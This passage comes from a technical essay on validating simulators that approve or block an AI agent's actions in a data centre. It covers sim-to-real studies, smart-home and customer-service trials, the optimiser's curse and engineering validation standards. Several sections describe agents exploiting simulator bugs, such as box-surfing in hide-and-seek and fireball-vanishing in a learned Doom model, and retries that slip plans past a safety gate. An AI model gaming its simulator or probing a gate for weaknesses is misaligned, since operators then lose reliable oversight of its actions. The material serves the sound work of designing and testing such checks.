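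Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested three published simulators with five policies, using 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but was unrelated to it when they altered the lighting or blurred the images. These figures are rough, since each policy had only five real attempts at each task under each kind of change. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found better agreement for SIMPLER with five other policies, equivalent to putting eight of the ten possible pairs in the right order.

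A fault in one part of a simulator can spoil its rankings of policies. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), the simulator RoboTwin ranked a policy first that came fourth on a real robot. After the researchers fixed how RoboTwin computes contact between objects, the rank correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.40 to 0.97. Agreement also depends on the kind of task. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 once the researchers included three that needed precision. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that such agreement holds only for the policies and conditions tested, and the same limit applies to statistical methods that combine simulated and real trials.

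### Predicting failures is harder than predicting success

A simulator that predicts task success well may still predict safety violations poorly. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave robots household tasks with separate safety rules, so a robot could complete a task and still break a rule. It compared three policies in four matched settings, running each policy 30 times per setting in simulation and 30 times on a real arm. Across the 12 combinations of policy and setting, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for completing the task but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule.

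Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because an automatic monitor judged the simulated runs and a human operator judged the real ones. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. But the same kinds of accident happened in simulation and on the real arm. In both, for example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer.

Google DeepMind also found that simulation can reveal possible hazards. In its video simulator, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and a robot told to close a laptop did so with scissors lying on it. The team saw the same behaviour when it recreated the scenes with props. This is useful, but a simulator used to approve or block actions must also identify the particular action that will cause harm.

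Some learned simulators predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave published world models for robots sequences of actions that had already failed when the researchers ran them. One model predicted success for about 80 percent of a set of 484 failures from a physics simulator. Another model's predictions looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 failed attempts by a real arm to pick up and place a cup. The predictions changed too little when the actions changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the usual training data show only one action in each situation, not what a different action would have done.

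They then deliberately spoiled successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, ran the altered actions and trained the models on the results. The 80 percent fell to an average of 38 percent over four training runs, and the 27 wrong predictions on the real arm fell to ten. In one of those runs, the rate at which the model predicted failure for actions that worked also rose, from 31 to 38 percent. A gate using such a model would wrongly clear fewer actions but block more harmless ones. A planner that searches for the highest predicted success would make the remaining errors more dangerous.

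A learned simulator can still rank policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a learned simulator's scores and a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. This simulator is a different model from those Xu and colleagues tested, and it may be better at recognising failure. The correlation can't show whether it is, because a simulator can overestimate how well every policy will do and still rank them correctly.

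### SimVerity and the light that was still on

SimVerity checks individual passes instead of averages. Zhan, Li and colleagues took scenarios from SimuHome, a simulator for AI agents that run smart homes, and repeated them in a real home with ordinary smart lights. They used a camera to check whether each light had changed. They counted the camera's readings only if a test in the same session had shown that it could distinguish on from off, with a difference in brightness at least 20 times the typical scatter in its readings. They discarded two early sessions, one at dusk and one at midday, that failed their checks. If the evidence for a trial was missing, they recorded no verdict, so that missing data would not count as agreement.

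The simulator cleared all 240 light trials in the main set. Whether the real home passed depended on what the researchers checked and when:

| What the researchers checked | Fixed commands, cleared by SimuHome | Live AI agent, cleared by SimuHome | Door sensor and lamp, cleared by a software copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, at the moment set for that check | 240 of 240 failed | 32 of 32 failed | not tested |
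| The state the software reported after the command | 20 of 240 failed | 4 of 32 failed | 53 of 132 failed |
| What the camera saw at the chosen moment | 42 of 240 failed | 12 of 32 failed | 38 of 132 failed |
| The state once everything had settled | 0 of 240 failed | 0 of 32 failed | 0 of 132 failed |

The same 240 passes therefore have a false clearance risk of 100, 8, 17.5 or 0 percent. All 42 failures that the camera caught happened while a light was switching off, in checks made within the first quarter of a second. The simulator treated the command as done, but a real lamp needs time to receive it and dim. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, this delay is an action gap. Checks made only after the lamp had settled would have found no failures.

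A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters for a lamp. It matters more for a heater, or when an agent reads the state immediately and bases its next action on it. Some delays were much longer. After someone switched on a television without using the smart-home software, the software kept showing the old state, for at least about 160 seconds in the two best-measured cases. This is an observation gap, because an agent would be acting on old information.

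The cooling gate has the same problem over a longer period. The inlet air might be at 26 °C five minutes after the fans slow down and at 27.4 °C after 40 minutes. Engineers who compared the simulator with the building only at five minutes would record a success and miss that the air later exceeded the 27 °C limit.

Zhan, Li and colleagues also tried to predict which passes would fail in reality. They grouped the earlier trials by what each trial had checked, by the direction or stage of the change, and by the type of set-up. They estimated the risk for each group as (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), where *k* of the group's *n* passes had failed in reality, so nine failures in 20 passes would give 45 percent. They fixed these estimates before testing them on an arrangement they had not yet measured physically, in which a door sensor controls a lamp.

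The passes in this test came from a copy of the home's real control software connected to virtual devices. The copy was much closer to the real system than SimuHome was, but 38 of the 132 passes still failed the camera check. Running the real software did not help the copy reproduce delays that arise in the sensor and the lamp.

The researchers scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25.

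| Method | First round (36 trials) | Second round (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass, with a risk of 1 percent | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average risk for the set-up, whatever the check | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| SimVerity's risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Table of each device's measured delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

Trusting the simulated pass was the worst method in both rounds. SimVerity's estimates beat the average for the set-up in all 11 sessions. But in the second round, when the researchers used curtains to control the light, the simple table of device delays did better than SimVerity in seven of the eight sessions. Measuring the actual device seems best in steady conditions. SimVerity's broader groups may help more when conditions change, but the first round's three sessions are too few to show that.

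In one comparison, a second simulator caught none of the failures that the first had missed. Zhan, Li and colleagues compared SimuHome's output with that of S5-HES, another smart-home simulator, on 160 trials with known physical results. S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not assess the 40 trials that the researchers had checked after a twentieth of a second. The two simulators agreed on all of the other 120, including 21 that both passed even though the camera had recorded a failure.

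Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the false clearance risk only from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, and it did so by leaving a quarter of the trials undecided. Ord and colleagues recommended using several predictions that do not share assumptions, but both simulators left out the time a real light takes to change, so the second could not correct this error in the first.

Live agents caused a further difficulty, because an engineer learns little from a simulated pass if the agent then acts differently in the real home. One agent, which planned its steps before acting, matched the test scenarios in all 32 physical trials, but in simulation a planning agent and an agent that decided one step at a time did so only 52 to 88 percent of the time. The step-by-step agent rose to 100 percent when the researchers changed the language model and the service that ran it, so the result depended on the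 whole configuration and not just on the agent's design.

SimVerity's results come from a small set of harmless devices. The prediction test covered one arrangement in one home, and six of the eight sessions in the second round produced identical results, so the sessions don't count as eight independent confirmations. Trials at two other sites, an office and a second home, found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state. The software there reported a relay's change only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras at those sites could not time changes of less than a second, so the trials did not test for the failures that the first home's camera caught. The percentages therefore apply to the particular devices and software tested and can't serve as a general failure rate for smart homes.

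### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

People are harder to simulate than objects, and developers often use language models to play them. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a model plays an airline passenger or an online shopper while the agent tries to help within the company's rules. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 paid participants. The participants and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, and three participants attempted each task.

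The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest one. A company that required 70 percent success could approve this agent based on a simulated test, although it fell short with people.

The simulated customers were more helpful than real ones. People kept their messages short in 29 percent of turns and were polite in 15 percent, compared with 1 percent and 49 percent for GPT-4o. A simulated shopper might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would say only that they needed help with a return. This is an observation gap in Liu and colleagues' scheme, because the agent starts with information that a real customer would not have given. When a conversation went badly, people complained more, while some simulators more often suggested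 another approach. This is a transition gap, because the customer's reply is the environment's response to the agent.

Agents succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the role-play instructions, so a harder simulated customer is not necessarily a more realistic one. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The researchers also gave one simulator a description of how real customers behave. Some aspects of its behaviour improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

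The study also found that τ-bench's scores often differed from the human customers' judgments. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success if the final database matches the expected one. The customers rated 33 percent of the conversations that passed this check as failures or only partial successes, and 71 percent of those that failed it as successes. Better simulated customers would not fix this, because the customers in these conversations were real people. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

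The participants were role-playing, with no real trip or refund at stake. They were mostly English speakers in the United States, and the main results cover one agent. Many of the simulators were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but developers would need new human trials to find out. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain in which the agent will work.

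### How many matched trials would be enough

The most useful evidence about any simulator would be a count of the actions that passed in it but failed in reality. The trials should match the conditions in which the simulator will screen an agent's actions, and should measure real outcomes with an instrument that doesn't depend on the simulator. The people running the trials also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure and how long to wait for one.

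The number of trials needed depends on how much risk the operator can accept. All 240 of SimuHome's passes held up once the lights had settled. Even if those trials were independent, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the risk of a false clearance would be about 1.2 percent. With that risk, a cooling gate that released an action every five minutes could allow three or four failures a day. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 matched trials without a failure, and even a risk of one in a thousand could mean two failures a week at that rate.

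A data centre could collect 3,000 comparisons in under two weeks, but they would all come from the same spell of weather. Fewer comparisons spread over a year that included a heatwave and a failed chiller would be better evidence. Customer-service companies could run a random sample of tasks with real customers each time they change the agent or the simulator. Where one failure would be a disaster, engineers would have to count milder failures instead, as Ord and colleagues suggested.

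Repeating the count at several sites would also help show whether a simulator's risk of false clearance stays just as low in buildings where nobody has calibrated it. If it does, a simulated pass could justify an action without much further testing. If the risk varies widely between buildings, each operator would have to measure it locally before relying on the gate.

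## What planning does to a simulator's errors

A count of false clearances applies only to actions chosen the way the trial actions were. In the running example, engineers validated the cooling simulator on 200 fan-speed changes that they picked without looking at its forecasts. An agent that plans with the simulator picks actions with favorable forecasts, and some of those forecasts are favorable only because they are wrong. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore mislead a planner, and the risk grows with the length of the plan.

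### How errors grow from step to step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a safety guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each step and n is the number of steps. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps, or three and a half days of cooling decisions.

That bound treats any error as a possible disaster. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far errors can distort a policy's predicted total reward. It assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each reward counts for 99 percent as much as it would one step earlier, so a perfect reward at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as:

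|true value − predicted value| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in any predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states.

Suppose the simulator predicts rewards perfectly and ε_T is 0.01, which means that it assigns at most half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out that a simulator that is 99.5 percent right at every step could misjudge a policy by about half of the whole scale.

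Bounds like this are often loose. The usual proof adds another half percent of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 percent. Lobel and Parr corrected that mistake and got a bound of about 33.1 for the same case. They also proved that no smaller bound is possible, but their worst case is unusual. One state gives the full reward forever and another gives nothing, and the simulator wrongly predicts a small chance, at each step, of moving permanently from the first to the second. Errors in a cooling forecast usually have smaller effects, because some cancel out, an overheated aisle can cool down again, and new sensor readings correct the forecast's starting point every five minutes.

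In practice the lemma can also be too reassuring. Like the guarantee for DCVerse, it depends on the simulator's largest error, but engineers measure the average error over their tests. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version for average errors, with an extra term for how much the agent's policy differs from the policy that collected the data. Suppose the cooling simulator is wrong only when neighbouring fans run at very different speeds, which happened in one of a thousand test conditions. If that arrangement looks cheap to run, a planner will choose it every time, and the error rate will rise from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

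### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Choosing the plan with the best forecast misleads an agent even when the simulator has no such weak spot. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 cooling plans, all of which would really produce a peak inlet temperature of 27.5 °C. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The forecast for a randomly picked plan is correct on average, but the lowest forecast is about 1.6 °C too low. The agent therefore sees a forecast of 25.9 °C and expects to stay well under the 27 °C limit.

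James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the effect can happen even when a model is highly accurate on its training data.

| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the coolest-looking plan |
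|---|---|
| 1 | 0 °C |
| 10 | 0.77 °C |
| 100 | 1.25 °C |
| 1,000 | 1.62 °C |
| 10,000 | 1.93 °C |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 °C |

Most of the underestimate comes from the first few comparisons, and it grows slowly after that. Error size matters more than the number of comparisons, since halving the errors' standard deviation halves every figure in the table.

The example is severe because all the plans are equally bad, so the agent's choice depends only on the simulator's errors. If the true peaks also varied, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the plan predicted to be coolest out of 1,000 would on average be only about 0.4 °C warmer than predicted, and it would actually be among the coolest. In actual simulators, similar plans also tend to share errors. An error common to all the plans doesn't change which one the agent picks, but it can still make a plan that exceeds the limit appear to stay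 within it.

### Agents that found the bugs

A bug is more dangerous than a random error because it produces the same wrong result every time, so an agent can learn to rely on it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from evolutionary computing, in which a program repeatedly varies its best designs and keeps the improvements. When Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures, some moved by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. In another experiment, the length of the simulator's time step depended on the creature's body. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps large and errors in the physics easier to exploit.

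*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to press a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Both tricks depended on MuJoCo, a hand-written physics simulator that many robotics researchers use.

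Learned simulators have the same problem. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent found a way of moving that, in some rounds, kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting. It could also move in a way that made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could also read the network's internal state, which made the flaws easier to find.

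Developers have patched many of these bugs, but current simulators have others. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* describes robot benchmarks in which a policy sets an object down correctly and the simulator then flings it away. The bug can begin and end between two video frames, so a person watching sees the object fly off but can't see why. The paper's audit tool records every step of the physics and flags any object that starts moving faster than the robot's contact or gravity can explain. It then replays the same commands with one simulator setting changed. These bugs made good policies fail, so no agent was exploiting them, but a planner could also come across a bug that makes a bad plan succeed.

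### When more search helps and when it hurts

Recent experiments show that searching harder sometimes makes planners worse, as it would if they were exploiting the simulator's errors, but that planners also fail because they search too little. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these failures apart. Its planners looked for robot actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. When a planner failed, the researchers used the same world model to score a sequence of actions that they knew would work. If that sequence scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the model had scored a bad plan too highly.

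On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, most failures came from too little search. Trying four times as many plans raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with one world model, and from 68 to 70 with another. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, every failure involved an overrated plan. The larger search improved the predicted result on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with the first model and rose from 27 to 34 with the second, a rise that could be chance.

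On Metaworld, the scoring rule worked well when applied to what really happened, ranking a success above a failure 94 percent of the time. Applied to the first model's predictions, it did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Jia and colleagues also went back to PushT and changed only how precisely the world model's numbers were stored. A planner that began its search from recorded demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new episodes with the full-precision version of the first model and 6 with a four-bit version. Averaging the demonstrations, without any model, solved 53.

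Other studies also found that poor search can limit a planner's success. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics of the task, and the planner barely improved because it still missed good plans. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that a wider search raised success even though the same model scored the plans. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a planner that follows the model's gradients, a more directed kind of search, would exploit errors more than planners that sample plans at random, and found that all of them overestimated their results by similar amounts. By contrast, *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) found that a planner given 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at one decision succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 attempts, respectively. All the differences came from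 a single scene, so this is weak evidence that more planning hurts.

These findings fit the calculation for the cooling plans. More search helps only while the real differences between plans are larger than the errors in their forecasts. The planner's predicted scores improve with more search either way, so an operator can't use them to tell whether it is still helping.

A planner can also fail because of errors in its measure of success. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave a planner the exact simulator of its task but a learned scorer, a small network trained on people's judgements of which of two clips was better. One scorer, trained on 300 of one author's comparisons of drawer-opening, ordered 97 percent of new pairs correctly. The planner's starting policy opened the drawer in all ten runs. After a hard search for the highest score, the drawer stayed shut in all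 20 runs, with the arm pulling at the air about 10 cm short of the handle, and the true return was 76 percent lower.

Bakshi and Bose traced much of the trouble to 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. A planner compares many similar plans, so its results depend more on those fine distinctions than on the obvious ones that make up most of an accuracy figure. When they replaced the exact simulator with a learned model and gave the planner a perfect scorer, the planner still did better than the original policy. A validated simulator would therefore not protect an operator whose definition of harm is a learned network. The temperature limit in the cooling example avoids this problem because the operator can check it with a thermometer.

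### How retries turn a gate into a search

A simulator gate starts with an advantage over a planner that searches the simulator. If the agent made its plan without consulting the gate's simulator, the plan wasn't chosen because that simulator's errors made it look good. The simulator's forecast is as likely to be too warm as too cool, and the engineers' validation figures still apply, as long as the plan stays within the conditions they tested.

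Each retry reduces that advantage. Suppose every plan the agent can come up with would actually peak at 27.5 °C, and the gate releases only plans with a predicted peak of 26.5 °C or less. With the same errors as before, a single plan has a 2.3 percent chance of a false clearance. If the agent submits a different plan after every rejection, even without trying to fool the gate, the chance that one gets through is 21 percent after ten attempts, about 50 percent after 30 and 90 percent after 100.

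Some existing designs contain loops like this. When the optimiser in Cruzes's proposal retries after a rejection, it discards the plans that the digital twin correctly rejected and leaves those the twin may have misjudged. In DCVerse, the policies whose proposals compete at the gate were trained in the twin that the gate uses, so a long search for high scores had taken place before the gate checked any proposals.

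Bakshi and Bose tested a similar loop, in which a learned verifier picks the best of several slightly altered actions. On the drawer task, using a verifier trained on 500 comparisons to pick from 16 actions gave a true return of 530, compared with 755 for taking one altered action at random. With 2,000 comparisons, using the verifier was better than picking at random for every number of candidates they tried. Choosing among many candidates is therefore safe when the verifier is good enough at telling those particular candidates apart.

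An operator can limit the damage by counting attempts. After a few rejections, the gate could hand over to the fallback controller instead of checking another plan, or it could become stricter with each retry. To keep the risk in the example at 2.3 percent over ten attempts, the gate would have to release only plans with a predicted peak of about 26.1 °C or less, so it would refuse more harmless plans. Telling the agent only that a plan failed, without the predicted temperature, makes it harder for the agent to find the simulator's errors, but also harder to find a plan that is actually safe.

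### What the remedies cost

Researchers have worked on planning with imperfect models for decades, and most of their remedies make the planner more cautious. One is to penalise uncertainty by running each plan through several models and lowering the plan's score where their predictions differ, on the theory that separately trained models will give similar predictions only where they have good data. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER*, a study of self-driving cars, that a planner that stays where its data are good can hardly do better than the driving in the data.

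Several models can also make the same mistake, as the two smart-home simulators in the previous section did. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers on the same comparisons and found that their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement raised the return on one version of the drawer task from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. The penalty made no clear difference on a plate-sliding task, and with the human labels the drawer opened in only one of ten runs.

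A worst-case planner goes further and picks the plan whose worst outcome, across every model that might be true, is best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces a formal version of this method to work from 2005. A cooling agent might have to assume a leaking door and a clogged filter on the hottest afternoon of the year, and it would use extra electricity every day as a result. The protection also fails if none of the models considered matches the real building.

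Bakshi and Bose proved what a planner can guarantee when only the size of its scorer's errors is known. If the errors vary as much from plan to plan as the scores do, no amount of search can guarantee an improvement, so the planner should not search at all. For smaller errors, they derived how much it should search. They tested this rule by estimating the errors from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, which they had ranked by true return. The robot then succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks, but its average return was only 86 to 94 percent of what the original policy achieved without a planner. The estimate also depends on who ranks the pairs. When they were ranked by the person whose judgements had been used to train the scorer, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, though correcting for tied pairs brought this back to ten.

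A short horizon gives errors less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead it is safe to plan:

*H* = ½ [1 + *m* + √((1 − *m*)² + 4*m*/δ)]

*H* is the longest safe horizon, measured as 1/(1 − γ), and δ is half of ε_T, the transition error in the simulation lemma. At horizons up to *H*, a policy that beats another by more than *m* in the simulator can't lose to it by more than *m* in reality. In the earlier worked case, δ is 0.005 and the horizon is 100 steps. To rule out reversals larger than one step's full reward, the horizon would have to be cut to about 15 steps, which is 75 minutes for the cooling agent. Allowing reversals of up to ten steps' full reward would extend it to about 50 steps.

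A planner with a short horizon misses slow consequences. Bakshi and Bose's planner looked 20 steps ahead. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with perfect scoring, and in most runs the robot fell over before the run ended. The planner had chosen movements that scored well for 20 steps but led to a fall after that. A cooling planner that looks only half an hour ahead could likewise miss a rack that overheats after 40 minutes.

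Planners can also stay close to plans that people already trust. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) restricted the plans an agent considers so that it could not fit them too closely to its model's errors. In an extreme case of this approach, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most similar demonstrations, which solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Letting the world model choose among those demonstrations solved at most 87. But averaging needs many demonstrations of nearly the same task, and it can fail badly. When the agent had to cross a wall through a single door, the demonstrations passed through the door at different times, and their average succeeded in only three of 64 attempts.

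The remaining remedy is to test the planner's chosen plans and correct the model with the results. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons on the planner's own attempts at the drawer task, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, above the original policy's 898 and about the same as the return from 2,000 comparisons collected in the ordinary way. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that its planner, trained through a fixed world model, could exploit the model's errors, and that retraining the model on new data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

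Somebody also has to carry out the doubtful plan. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can collect crash data on public roads, so they staged crashes in a driving simulator. Half-trained drivers and scripted disturbances caused the accidents, and an expert driving program labelled each moment with what the car should have done. The system then kept correcting its model from its own simulated driving. This is sensible where failures are dangerous, but the corrections then depend on the driving simulator, which has errors of its own. In the data centre, engineers could run doubtful plans at night on a hall with little load. They would also have to validate the corrected simulator again before using it in the gate.

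Even a real-world test can mislead if it always takes place in the same setting. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which an evolutionary program designed a physical circuit meant to produce a steady electrical rhythm. The winning design scored almost perfectly, but it worked as a radio receiver and depended on signals from the laboratory around it.

### An experiment with stronger and stronger planners

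In most of these experiments a simulator stood in for the real world, and the planners followed fixed recipes for generating plans. A strong AI agent could read the simulator's source code, work out where its equations fail and write its own search program. Testing the remedies against such an agent would require a physical system where failure does little damage, such as a small server room with electric heaters in place of servers.

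The researchers would validate a simulator of the room, freeze it and test planners of increasing strength against it. The weakest would submit one plan made without the simulator. Others would use the simulator to pick the best of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 plans, and the strongest would be a leading AI agent with the simulator's source code and unlimited retries. The researchers would test each planner with and without each remedy. They would carry out the plans that passed and record how far the measured peak temperature exceeded the forecast, how often it went above 27 °C and how much electricity the plan saved.

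They would also have to separate bad forecasts from poor search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines a model's error as the lowest failure rate any planner could reach with that model and a given amount of computation, and counts all further failures as search error. If a second planner fails less often with the same model and amount of computation, the first planner's search error is at least the difference between their failure rates. Scoring a plan that is known to work, as Jia and colleagues did, would help explain individual failures.

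Distinguishing a false clearance rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent would take about 2,300 released plans per planner. At an hour each, one planner's plans would occupy a single room for three months, so the researchers would want several rooms or a faster process than cooling. A remedy would pass if the rate stayed level from the weakest planner to the strongest and most of the electricity savings remained. If the rate climbed, a simulator's validation would hold only up to the strength of search engineers had tested, and operators would have to retest whenever they gave the agent a better model or more computing power.

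## How engineers validate a simulator

Retesting a simulator for every stronger planner would extend engineers' decades-old practice of checking simulators before relying on them. Engineers use simulators to make decisions about spacecraft, medical implants and much else, and several organisations have published rules for these checks.

The simulation researcher Robert Sargent taught the principle behind those rules, that a model is valid only for a stated purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) includes the same condition in its definition of validation. Suppose engineers approved the cooling simulator for comparing two fan designs. Under Sargent's principle, that approval does not cover using the simulator to clear an AI agent's actions, even if its code has not changed.

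### From the first question to the retest

Engineers begin by writing down what they will use the simulator for. Some medical device manufacturers support their applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with simulations. The FDA's guidance for them, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), asks for a precise question about the real world, not about the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but a manufacturer can ask whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.

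For the cooling gate, the engineers could ask whether the air entering every server in the hall will stay at or below 27 °C for the next hour if the fans change to a given speed. They also write down what other evidence they will consider, and they choose a pass mark before they see any results. For example, the simulator might pass only if the real peak temperature is more than half a degree above the forecast in at most one trial in 50.

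Next they verify the code, which requires no measurements from the building. They give the program problems with known answers. If servers release 100 kilowatts of heat into an airflow of ten kilograms a second, the air must warm by about 10 °C, so a program that computes 12 °C has a bug. The program also advances time in small steps, which introduces some error, so the engineers halve the step and rerun the forecast. A change in the predicted peak from 26.4 to 26.38 °C is fine, but a change to 25.9 °C shows that the steps were too large. Steps that are small enough on a calm night may be too large when a chiller fails. NASA includes this step-size check in every use of the simulator as well as in its development.

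The engineers then calibrate the simulator by adjusting quantities they can't measure directly, such as how much hot air leaks back into the cold aisle, until the output matches 100 earlier measurements. A close match is weak evidence of accuracy, because the engineers adjusted the simulator to produce it.

The validation test must use data that played no part in the calibration, which in the running example is the set of 200 fan-speed changes. The engineers make these changes on purpose because operating logs can mislead. Operators speed up the fans when the air gets warm, so fast fans and warm air go together in the logs, and a model fitted to them could predict that slowing the fans will cool the room. More generally, Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from predicting what would happen if someone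 deliberately changed the conditions. A simulator for an agent has to make the second kind of prediction, because the agent's actions are deliberate changes.

Some tests are too dangerous to run on the real system. For example, a metal implant can heat up in an MRI scanner, and manufacturers test predictions of that heating on a laboratory bench because clinical data are hard to get. Data-centre engineers could use a rig of electric heaters to see what happens above 27 °C. NASA accepts a similar system, or even a more detailed simulator, as a stand-in, but the result then depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the real system.

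The cooling simulator fails its test because the real peak was more than half a degree above the forecast in ten of the 200 trials, or one in 20. If the engineers use those trials to find and fix the fault, they need new ones for the next test. Otherwise they would be testing the simulator on the same data they used to tune it, a practice Oreskes and colleagues complained about. They could also leave the simulator alone and widen the safety margin. The FDA lets a manufacturer miss a target if the manufacturer can explain why the evidence is still good enough for the decision.

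Engineers also estimate how uncertain each forecast is and where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose unpredictable server load shifts the peak with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, dirt in the filters adds another 0.2 °C, and sensor error adds 0.1 °C. If these are independent, the total is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3 °C. With normally distributed errors, the real peak should be more than half a degree above the forecast about 5 percent of the time, and more than half a degree below it equally often. In the trials, the peak was that far above the forecast about 5 percent of the time but never that far below it. This imbalance suggests that the simulator leaves out something that sometimes warms the air, such as a door that people prop open.

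A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most affect a simulator's output. NASA wants the simulator and the real system to respond alike when an input changes. If slowing the fans by ten percentage points warms the simulated air by 0.9 °C, it should warm the real air by about the same amount.

The engineers then state the domain of validity, which NASA distinguishes from the wider range in which the program merely runs. For the cooling simulator, the domain of validity covers server loads of 30 to 80 percent, with every fan working.

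Finally, they repeat the relevant steps whenever something changes. After a small change to the code, they can rerun old test cases and compare the answers. If new racks are installed, they take new measurements in the building, and if the simulator will be used for something new, they return to the first question. NASA has developers write down in advance which changes to the real system would make the simulator obsolete.

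### Matching the evidence to the risk

The steps don't specify how much testing is enough. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging models of medical devices, and the FDA's guidance builds on it. Under both, the riskier it is to rely on the model, the more evidence is needed. That risk has two parts. *Model influence* is how much the simulation counts in the decision compared with other evidence, such as animal tests or clinical data. *Decision consequence* is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be.

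For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer lists several levels of rigour and picks one that suits the risk. In the FDA's example, a bench test might use a single sample, a few samples or enough for a statistical estimate. Applied to the cooling simulator, the scheme might look like this:

| What the simulator is for | Influence | Harm if it is wrong | Trials in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping an engineer choose a new fan, alongside the maker's own tests | Low | Low: a higher electricity bill | One |
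| Advising operators who also watch the sensors | Medium | Medium: some servers slow down | A few |
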